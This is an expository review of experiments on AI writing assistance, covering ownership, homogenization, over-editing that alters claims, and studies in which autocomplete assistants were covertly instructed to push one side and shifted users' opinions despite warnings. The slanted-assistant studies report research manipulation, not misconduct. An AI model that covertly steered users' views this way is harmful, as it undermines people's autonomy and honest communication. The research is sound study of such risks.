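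The other possibility is that the embedding model counts things that people don't regard as their style. One participant added two lines to a draft. The lines contained a typo and, like the participant's unaided writing, had no spaces after the commas. They raised the similarity score from 0.57 to 0.80, but it fell to 0.70 when the researchers corrected the errors. A writer who considers such habits mistakes could reasonably say that a corrected text sounds just as much like her. The study therefore shows a gap between measured and felt similarity, but it is less clear that the writers misjudged the likeness.

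Two features of the design probably affect the size of the gap. The unaided pieces were for different occasions from the edited ones, and people write apologies and wedding vows differently, so the scores may understate how far the editing succeeded. The researchers also excluded anyone who never edited a draft, which may have the opposite effect because the results describe only people who made at least some effort. Of the 81 who remained, 58 would rather edit a draft for future writing of this kind, 20 would rather write alone and three would use the draft as it was.

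### Who gains, and who keeps more

Whether readers prefer a text is a separate question from whether it sounds like its writer. *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Venice in which 360 people, mostly students of economics and related subjects, wrote about 150 words on what they would create if they could do it with their thoughts alone. A randomly chosen 212 of them had access to ChatGPT and could use it however they liked or ignore it. Four readers who did not know about the AI then rated each text's creativity from 1 to 10.

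Access to ChatGPT raised the average rating by about 0.3 points. The gain came entirely from people who used it, who scored about 0.4 points higher than those without access. People who had access but never sent a query did no better than those without it. Participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so the comparisons based on use were not randomised, though access alone is unlikely to have helped people who never used it.

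To estimate how much of ChatGPT's text people kept, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each final text and everything ChatGPT had written for that person, giving more weight to distinctive words than to common ones. It averaged between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on how they paid the participants. These averages appear to include people who never used ChatGPT. If those people were scored as zero, the average among users was around 0.55. The scores measure similarity, not the percentage of text kept, and there is no baseline from people who wrote without AI.

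Texts that stayed closer to ChatGPT's output got higher ratings. Going from no similarity to complete similarity was associated with nearly one extra point. People who asked ChatGPT for an idea tended to keep more of its language, but asking had no clear benefit beyond that. These are associations among people who chose how to use the tool, but they make it hard to call the heavy users over-reliant, because keeping ChatGPT's text may have been the right choice by the readers' standard.

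This fits with Jo and Raghavan's result better than it first seems to. Each of the Venice readers saw only four texts, too few to notice whether a hundred other people had written something similar. A draft can therefore improve nearly every text that starts from it and still make the collection more uniform. That uniformity does little harm to any individual writer, unless someone rewards her for standing out.

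Participants who had used AI more often in the previous year kept more of ChatGPT's text, in line with Jo and Raghavan's finding about experience. Participants with more books at home kept less. Atzori and colleagues suggest that people with more cultural resources may feel more confident working alone. This is possible, but the number of books in a student's home could reflect many other differences between students.

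Ability may also affect how much a writer can gain from the draft. A separate test of creative thinking predicted the ratings of the Venice participants without AI, but not of those with access to it. Similarly, Noy and Zhang found that the correlation between a professional's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, mainly because those who did badly on the first task improved the most. Keeping the draft may therefore be a good decision for a weak writer, at least for that particular text.

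### Pay, stakes and time

Two of the experiments found little sign that paying people for better writing makes them revise more. If people keep a draft to save effort, such pay should lead to more revision. Atzori and colleagues paid some participants according to their rating, some only if they had the highest rating in a group of four, and some by lottery. Neither the use of ChatGPT nor the similarity to its output differed significantly between these schemes. Noy and Zhang offered some professionals an extra $3 for a top grade, and the effects of ChatGPT on speed and quality were virtually the same with or without this offer.

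Jo and Raghavan's rewards did change people's behaviour, probably because the two rewards were for different things. In the other two experiments, more money depended on the same kind of rating, and ChatGPT's text already rated well, so people who wanted the larger payment had no particular reason to revise. Jo and Raghavan's originality bonus put a text like everyone else's at a disadvantage, and people rewrote more of it. Pay had no effect in Venice or among the professionals, but people there may still have kept the draft to save effort, since higher pay would only lead them to revise more if they expected the revision to earn them more.

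The stakes were also low in most of these experiments. Only a few dollars or euros depended on the results, and nobody sent the apologies or used the vows at a wedding. People may edit more carefully when their own name and a real reader are involved. The consultants are the main counterexample, because their results could affect their careers. The bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counted toward their annual bonus, and the company told supervisors who was in the top 20%. Even so, consultants with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand more often than those without it. However, the researchers had designed that task so that a 2023 model would get it wrong, and the consultants' mistake was in their analysis, not their prose.

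Time limits may explain some of the similarity in Jo and Raghavan's studies, although participants got a short extension if their text was the wrong length. People who wrote stories with AI used most of their time, averaging 18.6 minutes compared with 20.6 for those without it, so they were not simply pasting in a draft and leaving. Their stories became more varied throughout the session and might have continued to with another 20 minutes.

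Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the vows and apologies, because Baumler and colleagues set a minimum editing time and participants spent an average of about 100 minutes on the whole study. Participants seem to have stopped editing when the text sounded enough like them. This fits Fourie's prediction that people who start from an AI draft stop revising too early, but they may also have had no reason to continue because they were satisfied with the text. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could bring the writers back a few days later, show them their edited and unaided pieces side by side, and ask which they would rather send.

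All these texts were short, too. Jo and Raghavan's longest stories were about 350 words, which an editor can reread several times in one sitting. In a twenty-page report, reordering the argument or choosing different evidence takes much longer than changing the wording. A writer who revises such a draft sentence by sentence could change most of its words and leave its structure intact.

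## Experiments on who drafts first and who feels like the author

Writers can start from an AI draft, ask AI for help with a plan, or write a draft themselves and have AI improve it. Researchers have begun to compare these arrangements. Their main measure is psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own, which they usually assess by questionnaire.

### One essay, helped at different stages

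Gero, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Planning to Revision*, had 253 people write a short essay in three stages: an outline, a draft and a revision. They randomly assigned each person to get AI help with planning, drafting or revising, or no help. The planning and revising groups received suggestions they could take or ignore. In the drafting group, a model turned each person's outline into a complete draft, which the person then edited.

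Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel this piece of writing is truly mine" and estimated how much of the text and how many of the ideas had come from the AI. Human experts and a language model graded the essays on a nine-point scale based on the IELTS English test. The figures below come from an online summary of *From Planning to Revision*. The summary reports the planning and revising groups' estimates together as a single range.

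| AI help with | Ownership | Text credited to AI | Ideas credited to AI | Quality (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Highest | 2–4% | 2–4% | 5.69 |
| Planning | Slightly lower | 10–24% | 11–16% | 5.85 |
| Revising | Lower | 10–24% | 11–16% | 5.79 |
| Drafting | Lowest, down 1.65 points | 57% | 27% | 7.27 |

People in the drafting group had made their outlines without AI, yet they credited the AI with more than a quarter of the ideas in their essays. This was significantly more than in the planning group, even though that group used the AI only to help with ideas.

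An outline for a 200- to 300-word essay leaves a lot open, such as which example supports a point or why one claim follows from another. Whoever writes the sentences has to settle these questions, so a writer who hands over the drafting also hands over some of the planning.

The gap between the groups probably has other causes too. Participants often ignored the AI's planning suggestions or found that they repeated what was already in the outline, so few of its ideas could reach the essay. The percentages are also the writers' own estimates, and people found it hard to separate an idea from the fluent prose that expressed it. "The ideas were mine, but what resulted was not," one participant wrote. The drafting group may therefore have credited the model with points from their own outlines. The planning group may have made the opposite mistake, since Zindulka and colleagues found that people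 usually claimed a chatbot's idea as their own once they had put it into words themselves. Outside readers could check this by comparing each outline with the finished essay.

The AI drafts also made the essays much better, by about a point and a half out of nine, while help with planning or revising made almost no difference to quality. The results therefore don't show the steady trade-off between quality and ownership described in the summary. People who had help with revising lost more ownership than those who had help with planning, but their essays were no better.

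According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online training module that draws on several of these experiments, the drafting group changed the AI's draft more than other participants changed their own. Even so, about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived. The extra editing is only weak evidence against Fourie's prediction about stopping early, because people who write their own draft revise it as they go and have less left to change at the end, and because nothing depended on the essay.

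### Copying a text or improving one's own

Elena Hayoung Lee, a doctoral candidate at the University of Southern California, and her colleagues published a preregistered experiment in *Scientific Reports* in March 2026. They had 269 professionals in human resources, communications and management do two short writing tasks resembling their normal work. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, one group did the first task without AI, one copied and pasted an AI response, and one collaborated with the AI. Everyone did the second task without AI.

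In this experiment, "collaborated" meant that members of the group wrote a draft by hand and then used AI to refine it, as *Write the bad first draft yourself* describes. The word could also cover editing an AI draft, but no group was asked to do that.

After the first task, people who had copied from AI reported nearly 20% less ownership than those who had written without it. They were also nearly 10% less confident that they could do such a task unaided, and they found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. People who had drafted first and then used AI did not differ meaningfully from those who had not used it.

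People who copied also enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result than people who wrote by hand, by up to 29%. After the second task, however, those who had copied the first time were 21% less satisfied with their work than those who had written by hand both times, and they enjoyed the task less. Their confidence and sense of meaning had not recovered either. Those who had drafted first mostly avoided the drop in satisfaction.

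Yidan Yin, one of the researchers, thinks copying makes people reluctant to go back to doing the task by hand and shows them that they might be replaceable. Contrast could also explain much of the drop, because writing a memo feels like more of a chore right after pasting one in. The whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so the researchers could see that the effects lasted for one more task, but not whether confidence was still lower the next morning. They also can't infer a loss of skill from a drop in confidence.

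The rise in enjoyment matters even if the later drop is brief. People who decide how to work based on how the last task felt will copy again, because the drawbacks appear only in the next piece of writing. Fourie's present-biased author makes much the same mistake.

Lee's experiment leaves out people who get a full draft and then edit it seriously, the most common case in this literature. Gero's drafting group is much closer to that case, and its members felt less ownership despite their editing.

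### Does it matter who starts, or only who writes more?

The results so far fit two explanations. Writing first may preserve a writer's sense of ownership because she decides what the text is for before she sees another version. Or it may do so only because people who write first end up with more of their own words in the text.

Users of an AI tool for answering online requests for mental health support lean toward the first account. In *PeerPen* (2026), one of them described the work as "about a 50-50 effort" and felt most like the author when writing a response first and then using AI to strengthen it. Another felt reduced to editing the AI's work and would have preferred the reverse order. *PeerPen* concludes that who drafts first seems to matter more than how much each side contributes. These are a few people's accounts, though, and someone who only edits an AI draft has usually also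 written less of the text.

Older experiments mostly varied how much the AI contributed. The first study in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) dates from July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Thirty people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York in four ways. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words in one that GPT-3 had written, chose one from three GPT-3 postcards, and accepted a GPT-3 postcard unchanged. The more influence people had over the text, the more they felt it belonged to them.

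*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) compared sentence-length and paragraph-length AI suggestions. In 2023, 131 people each answered three argumentative prompts. They had no AI for one answer, could request next-sentence suggestions from GPT-3 for another, and could request whole paragraphs for the third, in varying order. On a 20-point scale, their sense of ownership was 3.66 points lower with sentence suggestions than without AI, and 5.65 points lower with paragraph suggestions.

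Quality, however, fell by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale when the AI suggested single sentences and rose by 0.18 when it suggested paragraphs. Dhillon and colleagues suggest that single sentences kept interrupting people's thinking, whereas a paragraph gave them a structure to work with. People who did not write regularly gained the most from paragraphs, about half a point. Satisfaction with the answers fell by about two points out of 20 in both conditions, even though the paragraph-assisted answers were slightly better.

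A third experiment comes closest to testing the effect of who drafts first. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, had 379 people write an essay or a story of 200 to 250 words. In one mode, the person drafted and ChatGPT could only polish the text. In another, ChatGPT drafted, and the person gave it instructions and decided what to keep. Feelings of ownership were lower when ChatGPT drafted than when people wrote alone (p < 0.001).

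But people in that experiment chose whether to use AI. Each could take $3 to write alone or a randomly set amount, from $1.50 to $4.50, to write with one kind of AI help. Judging by their choices, people would give up about $0.85 for an AI draft but only $0.10 for polishing. Those who took the AI draft may have cared less about the writing to begin with, which would lower their ownership scores even if ChatGPT had no effect. The researchers adjusted for pay, confidence and familiarity with ChatGPT, but they couldn't adjust for how much a person cared.

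Writers can also contribute through their prompts. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, found that people felt more ownership when the software led them to write longer prompts. That fits both accounts, because a longer prompt puts more of the writer's intention into the text and takes more work.

To separate the effect of who drafts first from the effect of how much the model writes, researchers would have to hold one constant. They could compare people who draft 300 words and accept a model's polished version with people who edit a model's draft, matching the groups on how much of the final wording came from the model. If the first group still felt more like authors, drafting order would matter in its own right. Without that evidence, the safer reading is that people feel less ownership as the model's share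 of the text grows, and that asking for a draft is the quickest way to make that share large.

### Goals that people retyped

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) studied personal goals for the new year, which are useless unless their owner acts on them. Low ownership could be harmless in a text that is finished once somebody sends it, but it may matter more for goals. In the preregistered experiment, 470 American adults who had not yet made resolutions began by writing at least 100 words about the past year.

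One group read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three of their own, each 30 to 50 words long. For the other group, GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on each person's reflection, which the person then had to retype word for word so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

The AI's goals were better by the SMART standard, averaging 4.69 out of 5 against 3.70 when a language model graded them. Human raters who graded 90 of the goals found a similar gap. But people who had retyped the AI's goals reported, on average, much less attachment to them on seven-point scales.

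| Rating (1–7) | Wrote own goals | Retyped AI goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Reflects what I truly want | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Able to achieve it in time | 5.70 | 4.98 |

Two weeks later, 332 participants returned, at similar rates in both groups. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken a concrete step toward at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those who had retyped the AI's goals. The first group also remembered their goals more accurately, even though the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. People's sense of ownership over the AI's goals had barely changed in the two weeks.

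Chi and colleagues explain this with a theory of psychological ownership from management research, which says that people come to feel something is theirs by investing themselves in it, knowing it closely and controlling it. People do all three when they write a goal, but almost none when they retype one. Ownership at the first session statistically accounted for about 32% of the difference in action. The researchers measured it before anyone could act, so people can't have felt ownership because they had already made progress.

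The study doesn't rule out that the goals were the wrong ones. It randomized who wrote the goals, but not how much ownership each person felt. Someone given a goal she doesn't want won't feel that it's hers and won't pursue it, and the low ratings on "what I truly want" suggest that this happened fairly often. The model had only what people had written about the previous year, in answer to questions that deliberately avoided goals. The estimate of ownership's role is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.81, which barely excludes zero. People also reported their own actions, which are easier to report for goals they chose with their existing plans in mind.

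The researchers argue that retyping, if anything, should have made people feel more involved than a normal AI tool would. But these participants could not delete a goal, ask for a different one or rewrite it until it fit, as an editor can, and that should have made them feel less involved. The experiment therefore compares people who chose and worded their own goals with people who did neither. People who choose their goals and let a model word them may behave much more like the first group.

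The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little general confidence in their abilities, and its effect on commitment was about 55% larger for them than for confident people. Noy and Zhang, and later Dhillon and colleagues, found that weaker and less regular writers also tend to gain the most in quality from AI text. The people whose texts improve most may also feel least attached to the result, although the experiments measured different traits.

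How much authorship matters depends on the text. A scheduling email only needs to tell the recipient the time. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) examines gratitude writing, in which people identify something they are thankful for and work out why it mattered. Participants rated writing together with the AI as more usable than getting guidance for their own writing, but those who took more of its suggestions felt less ownership and control. Someone who accepts a ready-made paragraph about her gratitude, even a good one, may not work out for herself why she is grateful.

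### What an ownership score measures

People mean different things by ownership. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 17 participants defined it by the human share of the work, while others mentioned their own wording and style, or the thinking they had put in. Writers interviewed for *From Use to Oversight* (2026) also disagreed, with some judging by whether the text contained their ideas and others by whether they had done the writing. Gero's participant who said that the ideas were hers but the result was not would score high on one definition and low on another, and she would have to average the two to answer a single question about ownership.

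The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Dhillon and colleagues told participants "You collaborated with an AI on this task" before asking how much ownership they felt, and that reminder may explain some of the measured drop.

A tool may raise a writer's ownership rating without the writer doing any more work. In *Who Owns the Text?*, people felt about one point less ownership, on a seven-point scale, of proposals written with generic AI suggestions than of emails written alone, though part of that difference may be due to the different writing tasks. The drop was smaller when the suggestions imitated the writer's own style. Draxler and colleagues found no such benefit from a model trained on each participant's writing, so the effect is uncertain. If it is real, it is a reason to distrust ownership as a sign of engagement, because a writer who accepts a good imitation of her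 style has thought no harder than one who accepts a generic sentence.

The more serious problem for studying over-reliance is that none of these questions measures whether the writer checked anything. Suppose an analyst traces every figure in an AI-written report to its source, finds them all correct and changes two words. She may feel that the report is hardly hers, but she has not over-relied on the model. A colleague who rewords a chatbot's argument without testing it may feel that it is entirely his. Jo and Raghavan's participants could also feel in control while keeping much of the AI's text.

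The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) describes a survey of 1,923 people in Canada and the United States. Those who challenged a chatbot's output or added their own research reported a greater sense of ownership. The survey can't show whether the questioning or the sense of ownership came first, and it relied on people's own descriptions of how critical they had been. People who feel confident about their work may well remember questioning the chatbot more than they did.

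Low ownership scores are often accurate. People who pasted in a response and said that it wasn't really theirs were right, and there is no reason to want them to feel otherwise. More concerning, people in Li and colleagues' experiment who started from ChatGPT's draft were less willing than those who wrote alone to take responsibility if someone criticised the text for misinformation, whether it was an essay or a story.

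Yet people still put their names to such texts. Draxler and colleagues had participants upload their postcards to a website with an open field for the author. People who did not consider themselves authors of the AI's text often left the AI out of that field, which the researchers called the AI ghostwriter effect. In a second study with 96 people, they compared this with the use of a supposedly human ghostwriter. Participants were more ready to say that the text belonged to a human ghostwriter than to an AI one, and the gap between whose text they felt it was and whose name they put on it was larger in the human case. So the habit is older than AI. It does no damage on a holiday postcard, but scientific journals make accountability for the work a condition of authorship.

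Together, the two findings suggest that a person can sign a text and yet feel less accountable for it. Whether she also checks it less is a separate question. An experimenter could test this directly by planting false statements in AI drafts, measuring each writer's sense of ownership before editing starts, and counting how many of the statements each writer removes.

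## Experiments on whether suggestions and machine edits change what a text says

To detect whether a model changes what a text says, researchers have given people assistants with a built-in opinion and have asked models to revise essays that people wrote alone. Ownership ratings can't show these changes.

### Assistants that take sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 508 participants an assistant that argued for social media, 491 an assistant that argued against it, and 507 no assistant. When a writer paused, GPT-3 continued the text in grey letters, and the writer could accept the words, ask for others or keep typing. A hidden instruction set the model's side, and the software repeated it just before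 the writer's latest sentence because the model otherwise tended to follow the writer's view.

Other people then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People without an assistant argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical one about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

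Convenience explains some of this. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, while those who took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. Participants set their own pace, though, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the topic. Few people let the model write the post for them. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took 11.5% entirely from the model.

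In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This is better evidence than the posts that the assistants did more than save effort, because all the survey answers were equally easy to tick. Each assistant moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, less than half its effect on the posts. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that people put some arguments into their posts without coming to believe them.

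Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with their assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. These groupings are uncertain because the researchers asked people about their earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant could already have influenced their answers.

### Warnings that did not help

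*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others from the same group. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some got GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests. Others read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and a control group wrote with no help.

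On a five-point scale, people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than the control group. Listing the arguments on an earlier page had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't seem to account for the whole shift. However, a suggestion that appears mid-sentence may just get more attention than a list people saw earlier.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users were self-selected, and they probably already disagreed with the assistant, since Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an assistant accepted less from it. That should have made a shift towards the assistant harder to find.

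In the second experiment, the researchers accounted for prior opinions by asking 1,097 people for their views weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not change. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others straight afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

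It isn't clear why the warnings failed. People may adjust their stated views to fit what they have just written, infer their views from it, or recall the arguments they have just seen more easily. A general warning also doesn't tell a writer which sentence to distrust. The experiments measured opinions only in the short term, so the shift may fade. The researchers deliberately slanted the assistants, so the results show how such an assistant could change its users' opinions, but not whether ordinary autocomplete does.

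### Suggestions with an accidental slant

A model can suggest one kind of answer more often than others without being instructed to. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks off. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans wrote with GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, and the rest wrote without suggestions.

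The researchers used embeddings to compare Indian and American pieces on the same topic. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 when both groups had them. To find out which group had moved, they also compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unaided writing. Suggestions moved the Indians towards the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans towards the Indians' by 0.12. A program trained to identify the writer's country was 90.6% accurate on unaided writing and 83.5% accurate on assisted writing. On the emails, which don't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

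These differences are less certain than the paper's very small p-values imply. The main similarity test treats almost 7,000 pairs of essays as independent observations, but they all come from the same 118 people.

The suggestions had little effect on which subjects people chose. When the essay was about a festival, the model always suggested Christmas first, but 3 of 24 Indians wrote about Christmas without suggestions and 5 of 36 did with them. For food, its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi. No Indian chose sushi without suggestions, while three essays written with them mentioned it.

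The descriptions may have changed more. One unaided essay on the Hindu festival of Diwali mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. An assisted essay also mentions lamps, but focuses on sweets, gifts and family gatherings in "a time filled with happiness and warmth". One unaided writer describes making biryani, a rice dish, in the Malabar style and serving it with lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted writer praises its "rich flavors and spices". Every sentence in the assisted versions may be true, so a writer checking for errors might find nothing to correct. But the researchers picked these examples from essays by different people, so we can't tell from them how often suggestions displaced such details.

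### Essays about money and happiness

In the trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 participants wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 had access to a chatbot running GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they chose. The researchers divided the 55 into light and heavy users. The 28 light users had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, according to their own reports and the transcripts. Most asked it for information or feedback, and 12 people chose not to use it for their essay at all.

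A separate model classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without AI. If 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The paper gives the p-value once as 0.017 and once as below 0.036. Both are under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is statistically significant either way, but the inconsistency is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

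Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI did. But they were about as satisfied with the result and reported struggling just as much. Light users' ratings were close to those of people without AI, and their essays were also similar when the researchers compared them using embeddings.

The trial randomised access to the chatbot, but participants chose whether to use it heavily. Someone with no firm opinion about money might both ask the chatbot for the essay and be content with a neutral one. The questions before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing habits, not money, so the researchers can't check for this. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid the problem, though it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

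Two published transcripts show how the model could have affected what the essays said. In both, it describes the relationship between money and happiness as "multifaceted". One participant asked it only for arguments, then wrote an essay in favour of money. The other told it to "reach a conclusion" and got one that partly supported each side.

### Three models revise 86 student essays

The second study in the paper avoids self-selection by starting from finished human drafts. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft's claims, evidence, reasoning and wording, and the students revised their own work. The researchers later gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, so they could compare each model's changes with the student's.

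They measured the change in vocabulary with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P(w) be the share of the original text taken up by the word *w*, Q(w) its share of the revision, and M(w) the average of the two. Then

divergence = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)],

where each sum runs over all the words that appear in that text. The result is 0 if the two texts use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. For the two versions of the camera sentence, which share five words, it is 0.52.

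The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With a general instruction to revise the essay, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini made changes nearly three times as large as the students', with many essays above 0.7. The models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, which made the essays less personal. In a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

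Some edits clearly changed a claim. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but that America is still not ready. The edit dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, so it no longer supported the conclusion.

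How often this happens is much less clear, partly because of the instructions. The paper's instruction for minimal edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which is a request for a complete rewrite. With the expert's comments, all three models averaged at least 0.57 on the divergence measure, more than Claude Haiku did for a general revision. The result is weak evidence of what happens when a writer actually asks for minimal changes.

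The grammar edits have a different problem, which is that the models also received the expert's comments on content and could not follow both those comments and the request to work on grammar. In one grammar edit, GPT-5 mini added an explanation of how hackers could cause crashes. The student had added a similar explanation when revising, so the expert had probably asked for it. Without the comments, grammar edits moved the essays' embeddings by 0.010 to 0.013. With them, the shift was 0.033 and 0.042 for the two models with reported figures, about three times as large.

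The students' own revisions also don't reliably show what they meant in their first drafts. One student's first draft weighed both sides and concluded that she was wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one. Her revision kept most of these paragraphs but added a firm thesis that society should not popularise the cars. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit stayed closer to her original position than her own revision did. Its general edit moved her argument in the opposite direction, supporting "continued development and careful integration", although only she could decide to change her mind.

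### When a rewrite changes the meaning

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from similar embedding scores. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, then compared the versions using one of the embedding models from the student essay study. The average similarity between a story and its rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90, against 0.22 for random pairs, which van Nuenen takes as confirmation that the rewriting mainly affected style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* treats movement in the same kind of embeddings as a change in meaning. Embeddings don't reliably support either interpretation, because they mix style with content and can miss even a negation.

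Van Nuenen's other results also make it hard to separate style from content. The rewritten stories contained fewer words that link causes to effects and more abstract language. If a narrator explains why she left a job and the rewrite replaces that explanation with a general reflection on leaving, the reader no longer learns her reason, even though the topic is the same.

Changing a single word can also change what a text says. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one small change to each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "often" to "always". Four models judged whether each altered passage kept the original meaning, once with only that change and once with the surrounding sentences reworded as well. Rewording raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model. One model approved a passage even though its response described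 a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

Giving the judges a short checklist of things to compare, including certainty, frequency and scope, cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. The judges were fairly small models and the changes were planted, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary edit strengthens a claim. The rewording may also have introduced other changes, since 20 of the 24 rewrites Kaliutau reviewed showed a possible shift beyond the planted one. The experiment does suggest that writers who ask a second model whether the first preserved their meaning should tell it what to look for.

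People also find it difficult to judge whether an edit has changed a claim's meaning. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) had models polish claims with instructions to preserve their meaning. The human annotators agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed, so any count of distorted claims depends on who the annotators are. Their agreement that changes were uncommon suggests that models distort claims less often than the most striking examples imply, at least when explicitly instructed to preserve meaning.

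### Newer models and better instructions

The models in the student essay study were small, fast versions, and newer or larger ones might edit more lightly. The evidence so far is that instructions help only partly. Van Nuenen tested instructions to improve a story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, and simply to rewrite it. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the stylistic changes by 32%, but all three models still pushed the stories in largely the same direction. The instruction did more to stop them from adding dramatic flourishes than from removing contractions and first-person words.

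Research on grammar correction has a clear target, since a minimal edit should fix the errors and change nothing else. Earlier work cited in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) found that the wording of the request alone could move GPT models between minimal edits and broader rewriting for fluency. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) finds that models still often correct too much. It has a model correct the same text several times and keeps only the edits that recur, on the theory that the model will correct real errors the same way each time.

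Models also differ greatly in how much they change unnecessarily. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) asked models to repair programs that each had a known small fix, so any further change was unnecessary. GPT-5.5 fixed most of the programs, but it made more than four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. The numbers don't carry over to essays, which have no single correct repair, but the results show that a capable model need not rewrite everything it edits.

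### Do writers reject the changes?

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether 1,501 British adults would catch and undo unwanted AI changes. For each of three political proposals, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the rating, the list or the participant's own paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

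Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly made small changes. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they explained that the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better.

More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which came from AI, and described the person behind each one. On 100-point scales, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 more confident than their own paragraphs did. They also made writers seem more hopeful and less angry. Averaged over 20 scales, the distortion was 4.8 points when the model rewrote the writer's full paragraph and 10.5 when it had only the numerical rating.

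This seems to contradict the essay trial, where heavy users became more neutral. One plausible explanation is that a model asked whether money leads to happiness covers both sides because it has no information about the user's opinion. In the British study, the model had the writer's position and could argue for it more forcefully than the writer had.

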